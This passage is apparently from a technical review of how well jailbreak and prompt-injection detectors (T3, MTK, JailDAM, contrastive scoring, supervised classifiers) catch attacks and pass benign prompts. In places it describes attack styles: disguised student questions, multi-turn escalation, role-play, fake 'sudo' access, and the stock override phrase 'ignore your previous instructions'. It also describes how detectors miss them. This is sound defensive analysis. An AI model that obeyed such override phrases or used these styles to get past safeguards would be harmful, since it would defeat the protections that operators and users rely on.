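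Even with a larger limit, an instruction of 20 tokens in a document of 2,000 supplies only 1% of the average under mean pooling, although it can also affect the vectors of the surrounding tokens. Builders can split long prompts into pieces and score each one, but every piece is another chance of a false alarm. If the detector flags 1% of harmless pieces and the pieces are independent, it flags $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%, of harmless prompts with ten pieces. To keep the planned false alarm rate for whole prompts, builders would have to calibrate the threshold on each prompt's highest piece score.

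### Replacing the encoder

The individual coordinates of an embedding have no fixed meaning. Rotating all of an encoder's outputs by the same matrix $Q$ leaves every cosine unchanged, because $(Qx)\cdot(Qy) = x \cdot y$. Training therefore does not favour any orientation. Two encoders place the same text in unrelated positions, so the distance between a vector stored from an old encoder and an embedding from a new one is meaningless.

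Comparing embeddings from two different models by mistake causes an error only when the vectors have different sizes. OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and text-embedding-3-small both output vectors of 1,536 numbers. A builder who swaps one for the other and keeps the old reference set will get a score for every prompt and no error message.

Embedding the reference set again with the new model makes the distances comparable, but it doesn't correct the threshold. Cosines from the E5 models mostly fall between 0.7 and 1.0 because the models were trained with a very low temperature. By the identity between cosine and distance, few pairs of texts are therefore more than 0.77 apart. If the appliance shop had set its limit at a distance of 0.9 with another encoder and then moved to E5, it would flag almost nothing. Moving from E5 to the other encoder could make it flag most customers. Smaller changes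 can have similar effects. Ahmed and colleagues put the word "query:" in front of every prompt before embedding it, and a reference set embedded without that prefix would no longer be comparable. Changing the pooling method or the point at which the software cuts long texts would cause the same problem.

Changing the encoder therefore means re-embedding the reference set, refitting the scoring rule, re-embedding the calibration set and choosing a new threshold from its scores. This requires the original text, so a shop that deleted its chat logs for privacy and kept only the vectors has to collect new logs. Builders who rent an encoder may have to make the change when the provider withdraws the old version. Detectors that use hidden states need the same work whenever the protected model is updated, because that model is also their encoder.

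## The case that normal prompts are regular enough to model

Anyone who trains a filter on known attacks has to keep finding and labelling new kinds, because an attacker needs only one that the training data missed. Ganguly and colleagues, who presented their detector T3 at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, argue that defenders should learn what safe use looks like instead. The appliance shop cannot list next year's attacks, but it has thousands of customer questions, and customers will probably keep asking about deliveries and error lights.

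The argument depends on safe prompts occupying a small part of the embedding space, despite their variety, and on attacks falling outside it. Ganguly and colleagues defend the claim about attacks by saying that a prompt has to depart from ordinary language to exploit a weakness in the model.

This claim is easier to defend if the filter doesn't have to catch every harmful request. Safety training already teaches a model to refuse harmful requests made in plain words, so the filter only has to catch those that get past this training. These ought to look odd, because the training covered the ordinary ways of asking. An attacker would need a prompt that is strange enough to get past the model but still looks normal to the filter.

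### The typical set

Ganguly and colleagues base the claim about safe prompts on the typical set, a concept from information theory. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, but it turns up only about once in 38,000 attempts. About 97% of the time, the sequence has between 4 and 16 tails, even though such sequences make up only roughly one in a trillion of all possible sequences.

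For a sequence $x$ of $n$ independent tosses with probability $p(x)$, the typical set is

$$A_\epsilon = \left\{x : \left|-\tfrac{1}{n}\log_2 p(x) - H\right| \le \epsilon\right\},$$

where $H$ is the entropy, the average information per toss, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. The entropy of this coin is 0.469 bits. For 100 heads, $-\tfrac{1}{n}\log_2 p(x)$ is only 0.152, so the most probable sequence is not typical.

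When an embedding has many independent coordinates with equal variance, most points lie at nearly the same distance from the mean. If there are $d$ coordinates, each with variance $\sigma^2$, the squared distance to the mean is a sum of $d$ terms, with an average of $d\sigma^2$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma^2\sqrt{2d}$. The distance itself is therefore about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, with a standard deviation of about $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$ however large $d$ is. With 1,024 dimensions and $\sigma = 1$, a typical point lies 32 from the mean, and 90% of points lie between 30.8 and 33.2. The points form a thin shell because, although the density may be highest at the centre, there is so little volume there that almost no points fall near it.

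Ganguly and colleagues looked for this shell in 10,000 embeddings from Alpaca and reported that the distances to the mean closely follow the theoretical distribution for 1,024 dimensions, with an $R^2$ above 0.99 on a plot of observed against predicted quantiles. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the theoretical distribution is almost a bell curve and $R^2$ only measures how straight the plotted line is, so most bell-shaped sets of distances would fit well. Their comparison of scoring rules also suggests that the cloud isn't a sphere. If every direction had the same variance, Mahalanobis and Euclidean distance would rank texts identically, but Mahalanobis distance separated safe from toxic text far better.

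The larger problem is that other kinds of text can concentrate just as safe text does. Insults, recipes and jailbreaks would each form a shell if their coordinates were only weakly dependent. A detector needs shells that don't overlap, and concentration doesn't guarantee that. Suppose harmful prompts have the same spread as safe ones but are shifted by six standard deviations in one direction. A classifier using that direction would make almost no mistakes. But the average distance from the safe centre rises only from 32.0 to 32.6, less than one standard deviation of that distance, so a detector using distance alone would have an AUROC of about 0.71.

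Attacks can lie closer to the centre than safe prompts do, so harmful prompts are not necessarily atypical, at least by Mahalanobis distance. In an appendix, Ganguly and colleagues use this distance to score six collections of harmful or adversarial prompts. The AUROC is 0.22 on MaliciousInstruct, 0.23 on XSTest, 0.25 on BeaverTails, 0.27 on AdvBench and 0.41 on HarmBench. Only JailbreakBench, at 0.54, is above 0.5. Many harmful requests are short, tidy sentences, so they may be more average than the safe prompts, some of which are long or peculiar.

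### How T3 scores a prompt

T3 therefore looks at neighbourhoods instead of distances to a centre. Its main reference set has about 40,000 prompts from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant (a collection of conversations written by volunteers). T3 embeds every prompt with three encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-large-v2) and scales each embedding to length 1.

For each encoder, T3 then calculates four numbers about a new prompt $y$. Let $X$ be the $m$ reference embeddings and $Y$ the batch of $n$ new ones that includes $y$. Let $B_k(z;Z)$ be the smallest ball around $z$ that contains its $k$ nearest neighbours in the set $Z$. The four features are

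$$\text{precision}(y) = \mathbb{1}\big[y \in B_k(x_i;X)\text{ for some } i\big], \qquad \text{density}(y) = \frac{1}{km}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\big[y \in B_k(x_i;X)\big],$$

$$\text{recall}(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\big[x_i \in B_k(y;Y)\big], \qquad \text{coverage}(y) = \mathbb{1}\big[x_i \in B_k(y;Y)\text{ for some } i\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

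Precision and density use a ball around each reference prompt, which is larger where neighbouring prompts are farther away. In the shop's logs, refund questions are packed tightly together, so each has a small ball, while a rambling complaint with few neighbours has a large one. Precision records whether the new prompt falls inside any ball, and density reflects how many it falls inside. T3 therefore allows more distance where reference prompts are sparse, unlike plain nearest-neighbour scoring.

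Recall and coverage use a ball centred on the new prompt, with a radius equal to the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts. Recall is the share of reference prompts inside the ball, and coverage records whether the ball contains any reference prompts.

With three encoders, T3 represents each prompt as twelve numbers. It splits the reference set into two halves and compares them to learn which combinations of these numbers are normal. It then fits either a Gaussian mixture with up to 64 components or a one-class support vector machine to these combinations, and gives high scores to prompts with improbable ones.

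Ganguly and colleagues also prove results about the features. If new and reference prompts come from the same distribution, the expected recall is $k/n$, the expected density is $1/m$, and precision tends to 1 as the reference set grows. If a share $\alpha$ of new prompts falls where reference prompts never occur, average precision tends to $1-\alpha$. Coverage can reveal a difference even when both kinds of prompt occur in the same places. Let $r(y)$ be the density of safe prompts at $y$ divided by the density of new ones, and let $m/n$ tend to $\lambda$. Average coverage then tends to

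$$1 - \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda k\, r(y)}\big],$$

which is highest when the two distributions are identical.

These results are about averages and may not help with a single prompt. With $k=5$ and $\lambda = 1$, average coverage is 99.3% when the two distributions are identical. If half the new prompts fall where safe prompts are half as dense as new ones, and the rest fall where they are one and a half times as dense, average coverage drops to 95.9%. That difference is easy to detect over thousands of prompts, but almost every individual prompt still has a coverage of 1. The proofs also apply to any two distributions, so a change in what honest customers ask lowers coverage just as an attack does.

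Recall and coverage also have a practical drawback, which is that they depend on the other prompts in the batch. Suppose a single jailbreak arrives among a thousand ordinary prompts. Its fifth-nearest neighbour in the batch is an ordinary prompt some way off, so its ball is large and probably contains reference prompts. If 500 variants of the same jailbreak arrive together, the fifth-nearest neighbour of each is another variant close by, so its ball is tiny and coverage falls to 0. The published tests resemble the second case, since they use up to 10,000 harmful texts from one source at a time, and Ganguly and colleagues describe on their conference poster computing the test statistics on a "mixture distribution". When they used only precision and density, their error rate, FPR@95, was about 20% to 35%, compared with 1% to 2% for all four features.

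A live service would seldom receive attacks in such neat blocks. It might well receive blocks of honest prompts, for instance if a washing machine developed a new fault and hundreds of owners wrote in on the same morning. Expected recall also depends on batch size. By the formula $k/n$, with $k = 5$, it is 0.05% in a batch of 10,000 and 15.6% in a batch of 32, the size Ganguly and colleagues used when they built T3 into software for running language models. That integration slowed text generation by only 1.5% to 6%, but they did not measure its accuracy.

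### Strong and weak results

Ganguly and colleagues define FPR@95 in the usual way, as a share of safe prompts, but their figures seem to be shares of the harmful prompts instead. The test on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, used 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones. The reported 22.17% matches 133 out of 600, but no whole number out of 1,500 rounds to it. Another test used 250 safe prompts and 46 attacks, and its figure of 4.35% matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250.

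The figures therefore seem to be the share of harmful prompts that pass when the threshold lets 95% of safe prompts pass, the convention Sun and colleagues use for images. If so, 2.0% means that T3 misses one harmful prompt in fifty while flagging one safe prompt in twenty.

| Test set | Harmful texts | FPR@95, Gaussian mixture | FPR@95, one-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Offensive tweets | 2.5% | 2.0% |
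| Davidson | Hateful and offensive tweets | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| HatEval | Hateful tweets about women and immigrants | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| AdvBench | Harmful instructions | 15.8% | 17.3% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments on news sites | 20.8% | 17.2% |
| OR-Bench | Toxic prompts | 22.2% | 25.2% |
| JailbreakBench | Requests for misuse | 53.6% | 45.4% |
| MaliciousInstruct | Malicious questions | 59.0% | 68.0% |
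| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| BeaverTails | Unsafe questions | 78.5% | 87.6% |
| XSTest | Prompts with alarming words, some of them safe | 81.4% | 87.6% |

T3 gets its best results on texts that nobody would send to a chatbot as a prompt. OffensEval, Davidson and HatEval consist of tweets, while the safe test prompts are instructions and questions, so a detector that flagged every tweet, polite or rude, would do just as well. T3 does much worse when the harmful texts are also instructions or questions. AdvBench is a partial exception, possibly because many of its instructions follow the same few patterns, which would help recall and coverage.

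The XSTest results are hard to interpret because the dataset mixes harmless prompts with unsafe ones, and Ganguly and colleagues don't explain how they labelled the harmless ones. If they counted the harmless prompts as harmful, some of the apparent misses are prompts that a good detector should pass. WildGuardMix, a collection of ordinary and adversarial prompts, has a similar problem. They counted every prompt marked as adversarial as harmful, including those whose requests were labelled harmless. On the human-labelled part of WildGuardMix, FPR@95 was 38.1% for the mixture model and 36.6% for the support vector machine.

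The OR-Bench result is also weaker evidence about over-refusal than Ganguly and colleagues claim. They fitted T3 to 3,500 of OR-Bench's safe prompts instead of the general reference set, so it was already fitted to treat sensitive but harmless prompts as normal. A shop that fits T3 to ordinary customer questions doesn't have this advantage. If 22.2% is the share of toxic prompts missed, it doesn't measure refusals of safe prompts.

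T3's lead over other systems is smaller than suggested by the 10- to 40-fold reduction in FPR@95 that Ganguly and colleagues report relative to specialised safety models. They compare its 2.0% on OffensEval and 3.5% on Davidson with 75.2% and 61.7% for DuoGuard, a small safety classifier that they call the best baseline. But in the same table, Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, gets 51.7% and 10.7%, so T3's improvement over Perspective on Davidson is about threefold. On CivilComments, Perspective's 14.1% is better than T3's result.

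Some rival systems did badly because of how Ganguly and colleagues scored them. Llama Guard answers "safe" or "unsafe", and they converted these answers into fixed scores. A threshold can't be adjusted finely with so few distinct values, and FPR@95 was 100% on nearly every set. When they scored one version using the probabilities of its answers instead, its FPR@95 on HarmBench fell to 36.0%, well below T3's 58.5%.

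Changing the encoder also had a large effect. When Ganguly and colleagues repeated the toxicity tests with encoders of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the support vector machine's FPR@95 on OffensEval rose from 2.0% to 41.1% and 39.8%, respectively. They stress that T3 still beat simpler detectors with the same encoders. However, their best figures clearly depend on the choice of encoder, even though they describe T3 elsewhere as robust to it.

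### Small reference sets, other languages and other subjects

If normal prompts are regular, a defender shouldn't need many examples to model them. Ganguly and colleagues report that 500 safe examples are enough for a high AUROC on most test sets and that about 1,000 bring it to roughly 90%. The safe test prompts came from the same corpora as the reference set, so the experiment measures how quickly T3 learns those corpora. Needing so few examples would suit a new service with little traffic, but the service has to predict what its future users will write, and a thousand early prompts may not be representative.

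The choice of examples matters more than their number. In one test, Ganguly and colleagues used hh-rlhf, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the better of two replies. They treated the chosen replies as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. T3 and every other method performed at chance. Many chosen replies contained profanity, and the two replies in a pair often had a cosine similarity above 0.95. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that the reference set must contain only safe text. But their appendix lists hh-rlhf as a fourth source for the general reference set. The main text names only the other three and describes the material as free of harmful examples.

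Ganguly and colleagues also make a more ambitious claim, that a detector fitted to general English prompts works in more than 14 languages and in specialised fields without retraining. Across 14 languages of RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts, the support vector machine's AUROC was between 0.977 and 0.982. Across nine languages of XSafety, another safety benchmark, the mixture's AUROC was between 0.947 and 0.960. For harmful prompts about code and human resources, AUROC exceeded 0.995 and FPR@95 was below 1%. For social media, FPR@95 was 12.1% with the mixture and 14.9% with the support vector machine.

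These experiments don't test whether benign prompts in a new language or field get through, because only the harmful prompts changed. The safe prompts came from OpenAssistant in the language tests and from the general corpora in the tests by field. A detector that flagged everything in Arabic, or every request containing program code, would have scored very well. The appendices contain no test with harmless Arabic questions or requests from programmers that T3 hadn't learned as normal. Ganguly and colleagues infer that harm leaves the same geometric trace in every language, but their data are equally consistent with a detector that reacts to the unfamiliar language or subject.

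It isn't clear that the language tests used an English-only detector. The appendix lists the reference data as 30,000 prompts from OpenAssistant, which contains conversations in many languages, and doesn't mention a language filter. If the reference data included other languages, T3 might pass harmless prompts in those languages, but the results wouldn't show transfer from English.

A method called HILL disguises harmful requests as questions from a curious student. Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 to 1,250 prompts from Dolly and tested it on 250 others and 46 HILL prompts. AUROC was 0.98, and the reported FPR@95 of 4.35% probably means that T3 missed two attacks. This supports the idea that disguised requests still differ detectably from normal prompts. But all 46 attacks come from one method, which may have given them a recognisable style. The experiment also includes no harmless questions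 from actual students, so T3 may have learned to recognise student questions in general.

### Following a prompt through the layers

Most of the harmful texts in the T3 experiments are tweets, comments or plain requests, but the best argument for modelling normal prompts concerns disguised requests that get past safety training. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (June 2026) tests its detector, MTK, on ten kinds of disguised request. MTK also relies on benign prompts being regular, but the regularity it uses is in how the protected model processes them.

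People build jailbreaks by wrapping a harmful request in text that gets the model to comply. As the model processes such a prompt, its hidden state should resemble those of harmful requests at some layers and those of harmless requests at others. For a benign prompt, the hidden state should stay close to those of other benign prompts at every layer.

MTK's developers plotted this for one automated attack on Llama-2. The jailbreaks lay closest to malicious prompts around layers 16 to 20 and drifted towards benign ones after about layer 22. Zhao and colleagues had seen a similar drift, but they found the early layers most useful for detection. With MTK, the deeper half of the layers worked better than the shallower half, and using all the layers worked best.

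At each layer, MTK ranks its reference prompts by how close their last-token hidden states are to the new prompt's, then averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign ones. If a refund question's ten nearest neighbours are all benign, their ranks run from 1 to 10 and average 5.5. If a prompt's 40 nearest neighbours are malicious and the next ten are benign, the benign ranks run from 41 to 50 and average 45.5. A model with 32 layers gives a sequence of 32 averages, and an isolation forest of 500 trees, fitted only to benign sequences, scores how unusual that sequence is.

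Ranks have an advantage over raw distances because the order of the neighbours doesn't change if one layer stretches every distance by a factor of ten. However, ranks depend on what is in the reference bank, and half of the bank is malicious prompts. The method's developers correctly say that it uses no jailbreak training data, since the malicious prompts are plain harmful requests. But unlike T3, it doesn't learn from safe prompts alone.

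The developers tested MTK on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each kind of jailbreak, they used 500 attacks and 500 benign prompts, with the benign prompts taken from OR-Bench and the non-toxic part of ToxicChat. The average AUROC over the ten kinds was 0.940 on Llama-2, 0.944 on Llama-3, 0.953 on Mistral and 0.923 on Vicuna. MTK had the highest AUROC of eight detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack. It also outperformed the others against attackers who knew how it worked, catching 76% of their attacks on Llama-2 and 85% on Vicuna in the main comparison. These results support the claim that disguised requests behave abnormally somewhere in the model, even when they read like ordinary text. This is also a fairer test of benign variety than T3 had, because ToxicChat consists of real user prompts and none of the reference bank came from it.

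MTK's reported false-positive rates come from a relatively easy test. On Llama-2, MTK caught 95% of one kind of jailbreak while flagging 5% of ordinary benign prompts and 2% of the sensitive but benign prompts in OR-Bench. SelfDefend, which uses another language model to judge prompts, flagged 55% of the OR-Bench prompts. The ordinary test prompts came from Dolly, which also supplied 300 of MTK's 800 benign reference prompts. OR-Bench supplied another 200, and MTK's developers had removed every OR-Bench prompt that the model refused. They argue that no detector based on the model's internal states could let such prompts through. They may be right, but removing those prompts leaves out the hardest cases. It also helps explain why MTK flagged a smaller share of sensitive prompts than of ordinary ones.

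The attacks also overlap with the bank, since the developers made their jailbreaks from AdvBench requests and the bank contains 100 AdvBench requests. Some jailbreaks may therefore be disguised versions of stored prompts, which would make the malicious neighbours easier to find.

Performance depended strongly on the examples chosen as normal for the bank. With malicious prompts from the SafeRLHF dataset, AUROC on Llama-2 was 0.929 when the benign prompts came from Dolly and 0.818 when they came from UltraChat, a large set of machine-written conversations. More examples didn't always help. Averaged over three kinds of attack, AUROC rose from 0.838 to 0.938 as the developers increased each half of the bank from 200 to 800 prompts, then fell to 0.906 at 1,600.

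MTK is also much less effective when false alarms must be rare. It caught 93% of one kind of attack at a false positive rate of 5%, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%.

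## The case that an unusual prompt need not be a harmful one

A one-class detector measures novelty, and its critics argue that new prompts can be harmless and familiar ones harmful. The appliance shop's legal paragraph is new and harmless. The question "Which address is order 5512 going to?" looks like hundreds of others in the logs, but it is dangerous if the person asking is trying to find a former partner who has moved away. A detector that compares both prompts with past traffic rates the legal paragraph as more suspicious, so no threshold can flag the address question without also flagging the legal paragraph.

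### The argument from network security

Sommer and Paxson (2010) raised this objection about computer networks in *Outside the Closed World*, which asked why so few organisations ran machine-learning anomaly detectors on live networks after years of academic work on them. They argued that machine learning is much better at recognising activity similar to what it has seen than at finding activity that is new. A spam filter works well because it learns from both spam and ordinary mail, whereas an anomaly detector learns only from normal activity and treats everything else as anomalous. That is safe only in a closed world, where the training examples cover all normal behaviour, and on real networks they do not.

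Sommer and Paxson added that errors have serious consequences, training data are scarce, traffic varies enormously, and sound evaluation is hard. They also described a semantic gap, in that the detector reports that something is unusual, while the operator needs to know whether somebody is attacking. They did not reject anomaly detection, but advised researchers to keep each detector's task narrow.

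The closed-world premise applies even more strongly to prompts, because a text box accepts anything, while a network protocol limits what a program may send. Errors also do at least as much harm, because customers suffer when a filter wrongly blocks prompts automatically.

Scarcity of data is the problem that applies least to prompts. Network operators rarely publish their traffic, but anyone can download large collections of chatbot prompts and jailbreaks, so builders of prompt filters can usually train on both classes. The semantic gap is also narrower. A person who reads the legal paragraph can tell that it is harmless, and a language model usually can too, but neither could tell whether network traffic is harmless from a list of packet sizes.

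### JailDAM and the medical images

A dispute about JailDAM, a detector for models that accept images as well as text, illustrates the objection. Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed JailDAM to catch jailbreaks that hide a harmful request in a picture. They designed it to work without attack data because, they argue, companies usually have a written policy on harmful content but no comprehensive set of jailbreaks to learn from. Existing detectors needed such a set, access to the model's hidden states, or several runs of the model for every prompt.

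JailDAM starts from the policy. GPT-4o turned it into 40 short concepts for each category of harm, which for privacy include tracking pixels and phishing attempts. CLIP, an encoder that handles both images and text, converts the concepts into embeddings, and these form a memory bank $P$. For an input $S$ with CLIP embedding $E(S)$ of $d$ numbers, JailDAM computes

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{E(S)\,P^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

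which gives every concept a share of attention, with the shares adding up to 1. It does this separately for the text and the image and joins the two lists. An autoencoder trained only on harmless inputs then reconstructs the joined list, and a large error marks the input as a possible attack. The score therefore reflects whether an input relates to harmful concepts in an unfamiliar pattern, which is different from being close to them.

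JailDAM also changes its memory bank during use. When one concept's share of attention exceeds a limit, JailDAM replaces the least-used concept with the part of the input's embedding that the closest concepts don't explain. The rule doesn't check whether the input was harmful, so a harmless question about tracking pixels could trigger it.

Nian and colleagues took their harmless inputs from MM-Vet, a general test of how well models understand images. Their detector's AUROC over three collections of attacks was 0.955, compared with 0.851 for the best competing method. Training took 15 minutes, and the detector was about 60 times faster than the next fastest. Updating the memory raised the AUROC on every collection, although on JailBreakV-28K it rose only from 0.853 to 0.873. That is hard to reconcile with the 0.947 in the main results. Their full defence also limits the damage from a false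 alarm, because a flagged input still reaches the model, with an added instruction that warns of a possible attack and tells the model to refuse harmful requests.

However, JailDAM's harmless inputs for training and testing came from the same dataset. The tests of T3, including the one on OR-Bench, had a similar limitation. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) reports how JailDAM performed on harmless inputs from outside its training dataset.

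The critics trained JailDAM on 80% of MM-Vet and first tested it on the remaining 20% and one collection of attacks, which gave an AUROC of 0.913. They then added two kinds of harmless input that it had not seen, text instructions from Alpaca and questions about medical images from the VQA-RAD dataset. The AUROC fell to 0.706. The average reconstruction error was 0.099 for MM-Vet, 0.158 for the attacks and 0.166 for the medical images, so the average harmless medical question looked slightly more suspicious than the average attack. The Alpaca instructions did not cause this problem.

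The critics put more emphasis on precision, which fell from 94.9% to 56.9%, but this is weaker evidence because adding harmless inputs to a test lowers precision even if the FPR stays the same. The share of attacks caught also fell, from 97.6% to 94.5%, although the attacks were the same. A fixed detector with a fixed threshold would have caught the same share both times, so either the critics chose a new threshold or the memory bank had changed.

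They conclude that JailDAM misclassifies distribution shift as malicious intent. The averages support this, but the test is hard for a detector trained on only a few hundred general images, and a hospital would presumably train it on medical ones. The result matters most for services that can't list in advance what their users will send, which is the closed-world problem again.

The critics also argue that JailDAM's original test was too easy. Using the same benign data, they scored inputs by plain Mahalanobis distance. This gave an AUROC of 0.994 with hidden states from LLaVA, an open image-and-text model, and 0.977 with embeddings from FLAVA, a separate encoder, compared with JailDAM's 0.955. If such a simple rule can separate harmless from harmful inputs almost perfectly, the two sets probably differ in many ways unrelated to harm.

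### Scoring a prompt against both classes

Builders want to know how likely a prompt is to be an attack, which depends on how common such prompts are among both attacks and benign prompts. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and that benign prompts have a density of 1 around a typical refund question and 0.001 around the legal paragraph. If attacks had a density of 0.1 everywhere, Bayes' rule would give the refund question a 0.01% chance of being an attack and the legal paragraph a 9% chance. But attackers rarely write about warranty periods. If the density of attacks around the legal paragraph were only 0.0001, its chance of being an attack would also be 0.01%. A one-class detector estimates only the benign density, so it cannot tell whether the legal paragraph's chance is 9% or 0.01%.

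The critics' alternative, representational contrastive scoring, compares each prompt with examples of both kinds. It uses the protected model's hidden state for the last token at a middle layer. To choose the layer, the critics ran pairs of nearly identical prompts through the model, one harmless and one harmful in each pair, and looked for the layers that separated them best. A small neural network then compresses the hidden state, which has 4,096 numbers in LLaVA, to 256. Its training keeps prompts from the same dataset together and pushes harmless and harmful prompts apart. If $z$ is the compressed state scaled to length 1, the nearest-neighbour version of the score is

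$$s(z) = \|z - z^{\text{benign}}_{(k)}\| - \|z - z^{\text{malicious}}_{(k)}\|,$$

where the two terms are the distances to the $k$-th nearest benign and malicious examples, with $k=50$. The Gaussian version fits a Gaussian to each training dataset. It takes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest benign dataset and subtracts the distance to the nearest malicious one.

Suppose the legal paragraph lies 0.9 from its fiftieth-nearest benign neighbour and 1.2 from its fiftieth-nearest malicious one. A one-class detector with a limit of 0.8 blocks it. The contrastive score is the first distance minus the second, or −0.3, which puts the paragraph on the benign side. A prompt that is far from both classes is harder to judge, because its score is a small difference between two large distances and is weak evidence for either class.

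For their main test, the critics trained on 1,000 benign and 1,000 malicious examples. They tested on 1,000 harmless inputs from three other sources and 900 attacks, including a type absent from the training data. The table gives results for the best-performing layers of LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, another open model.

| Detector | AUROC | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
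| JailDAM with contrastive scoring | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| Nearest-neighbour contrast, LLaVA | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| Gaussian contrast, LLaVA | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| Nearest-neighbour contrast, Qwen | 0.963 | 96.1% | 17.8% |
| Gaussian contrast, Qwen | 0.981 | 98.2% | 24.2% |

The method in the second row is the cleanest test of the idea. It keeps JailDAM's design but trains a second autoencoder on attacks and scores each input by the difference between the two autoencoders' errors. At these thresholds, it caught many more attacks but lowered the FPR by only 2.7 points, although false alarms were what the critics had complained about. Its higher AUROC suggests that a stricter threshold could trade some of the extra detections for fewer false alarms.

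A filter that blocks prompts would be unusable with an FPR of 10% to 24%. The critics reply that operators can set a threshold for an FPR below 1%, and that an AUROC near 0.99 means the detector would still catch most attacks. They may be right, but AUROC doesn't establish this, and they report no TPR at an FPR that low. The 10.1% FPR is also an average over 20 training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points. The critics attribute this variation to training a network of about a million parameters on 2,000 examples.

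They also claim that a detector needs the protected model's internal states, because simple classifiers on FLAVA embeddings had AUROCs of only about 0.6. But in their own table, the contrastive version of JailDAM reached 0.915 using only CLIP. The internal states helped, though a company that rents its model could still use contrastive scoring with an ordinary encoder.

Contrastive scoring can still miss harmful prompts that look ordinary. In a multi-turn attack, each message seems harmless, but the conversation gradually moves towards a prohibited goal. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* reports that both versions of the score failed to detect such attacks without examples of them. Adding five to ten examples sharply improved detection.

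### Harmless prompts that resemble attacks

Classifiers trained on attacks can also raise false alarms. A customer might ask, "Can I ignore the previous error code if the machine restarts?" A one-class detector fitted to the shop's logs would probably pass this question because the subject is familiar. A classifier trained on thousands of injections like "ignore your previous instructions" might flag it because the wording is similar.

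NotInject, a dataset by Li and colleagues, measures this kind of error using harmless prompts that a language model wrote around words common in prompt injections. A detector that relies on those words will flag the prompts. Li and colleagues found that guard models misclassified such prompts, and they put this down to shortcut learning, in which the detector learns the word instead of the intent. Shire and Kim (2026) report in *PIDS-Bench* that Li and colleagues also warned that NotInject may understate the problem on realistic prompts from varied fields.

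Shire and Kim therefore collected hard benign prompts from real corpora as well. The 1,472 hard benign prompts discuss security, system prompts, instructions and similar topics. Shire and Kim took 872 of them from public collections, selecting them by topic alone, and wrote the other 600 specifically to resemble injections. They trained three supervised detectors on 27,093 prompts, just over half of them injections. One was a logistic regression on word frequencies, and the other two were small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3. The table gives results at a threshold of 0.5.

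| Detector | F1, ordinary test | FPR, ordinary benign | FPR, hard benign from public collections | FPR, purpose-written hard benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.966 | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |

DeBERTa-v3 made almost no mistakes on ordinary prompts but flagged nearly a third of the hard benign prompts from public collections. Labelling errors can't explain this, since two annotators agreed on whether a prompt was benign in 199 of 200 cases. Raising the threshold doesn't help much, because in one training run DeBERTa-v3 gave 32.1% of the hard benign prompts an injection probability of at least 0.9. Across all thresholds and training runs, none of the three detectors combined an F1 of at least 0.95 with a false positive rate of 10% or less on the prompts from public collections. The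 lowest average false positive rate at that F1 was 22.6%.

These figures come from a stress test, and Shire and Kim caution that they don't estimate the FPR on everyday traffic. A service whose users rarely discuss security would see far fewer false alarms. The study also shows that suspicious vocabulary is weak evidence of an attack. A simple list of keywords and patterns caught 3.5% of the injections in the ordinary test but flagged 22.9% of the hard benign prompts, so these expressions were more common in harmless discussion of attacks than in attacks.

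Adding hard benign prompts to the training data prevented most false alarms only on similar prompts. When Shire and Kim added purpose-written prompts, false alarms on that kind nearly disappeared, but most false alarms on prompts from public collections remained.

Unfamiliar subjects caused further errors. Shire and Kim tested the detectors on harmless texts and injections from medicine, law, finance and programming. DistilBERT caught at least 99% of the injections in the first three fields but only 43.5% of those in code, where the logistic regression still caught 91.6%. In law, each of the two detectors flagged about 25% of the harmless texts, compared with at most 3% in any other field. (For DistilBERT, the legal figure varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 20 points.)

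The legal result weakens the main argument for two-class detectors. They should pass unfamiliar legal language because it has little in common with known attacks, but here they often flagged it. A classifier only learns to separate its training examples, so a new kind of text may fall on either side of its boundary. The harmless legal texts came from cases at the European Court of Human Rights, so they are only loosely comparable to a customer's paragraph about a warranty. Still, training a detector on attacks doesn't guarantee that the customer will get an answer.

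### Attacks unlike the training data

Defenders of one-class detectors can accept all of this and still reply that a supervised detector only catches attacks like those it has seen. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* tests this claim by sorting jailbreaks by strategy, then removing one strategy at a time from a BERT classifier's training data and testing the classifier on that strategy.

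| Strategy absent from training | TPR |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to play a character | 96% |
| Telling the model to act as a superior model | 100% |
| Claiming administrator ("sudo") access | 100% |
| Asking the model to simulate a jailbreak | 96% |
| Giving ethical reasons to break the rules | 92% |

When its training data included examples of every strategy, BERT caught 98.3% of jailbreaks. Leaving one strategy out therefore lowered its detection rate by at most about six percentage points, much less than the reply predicts.

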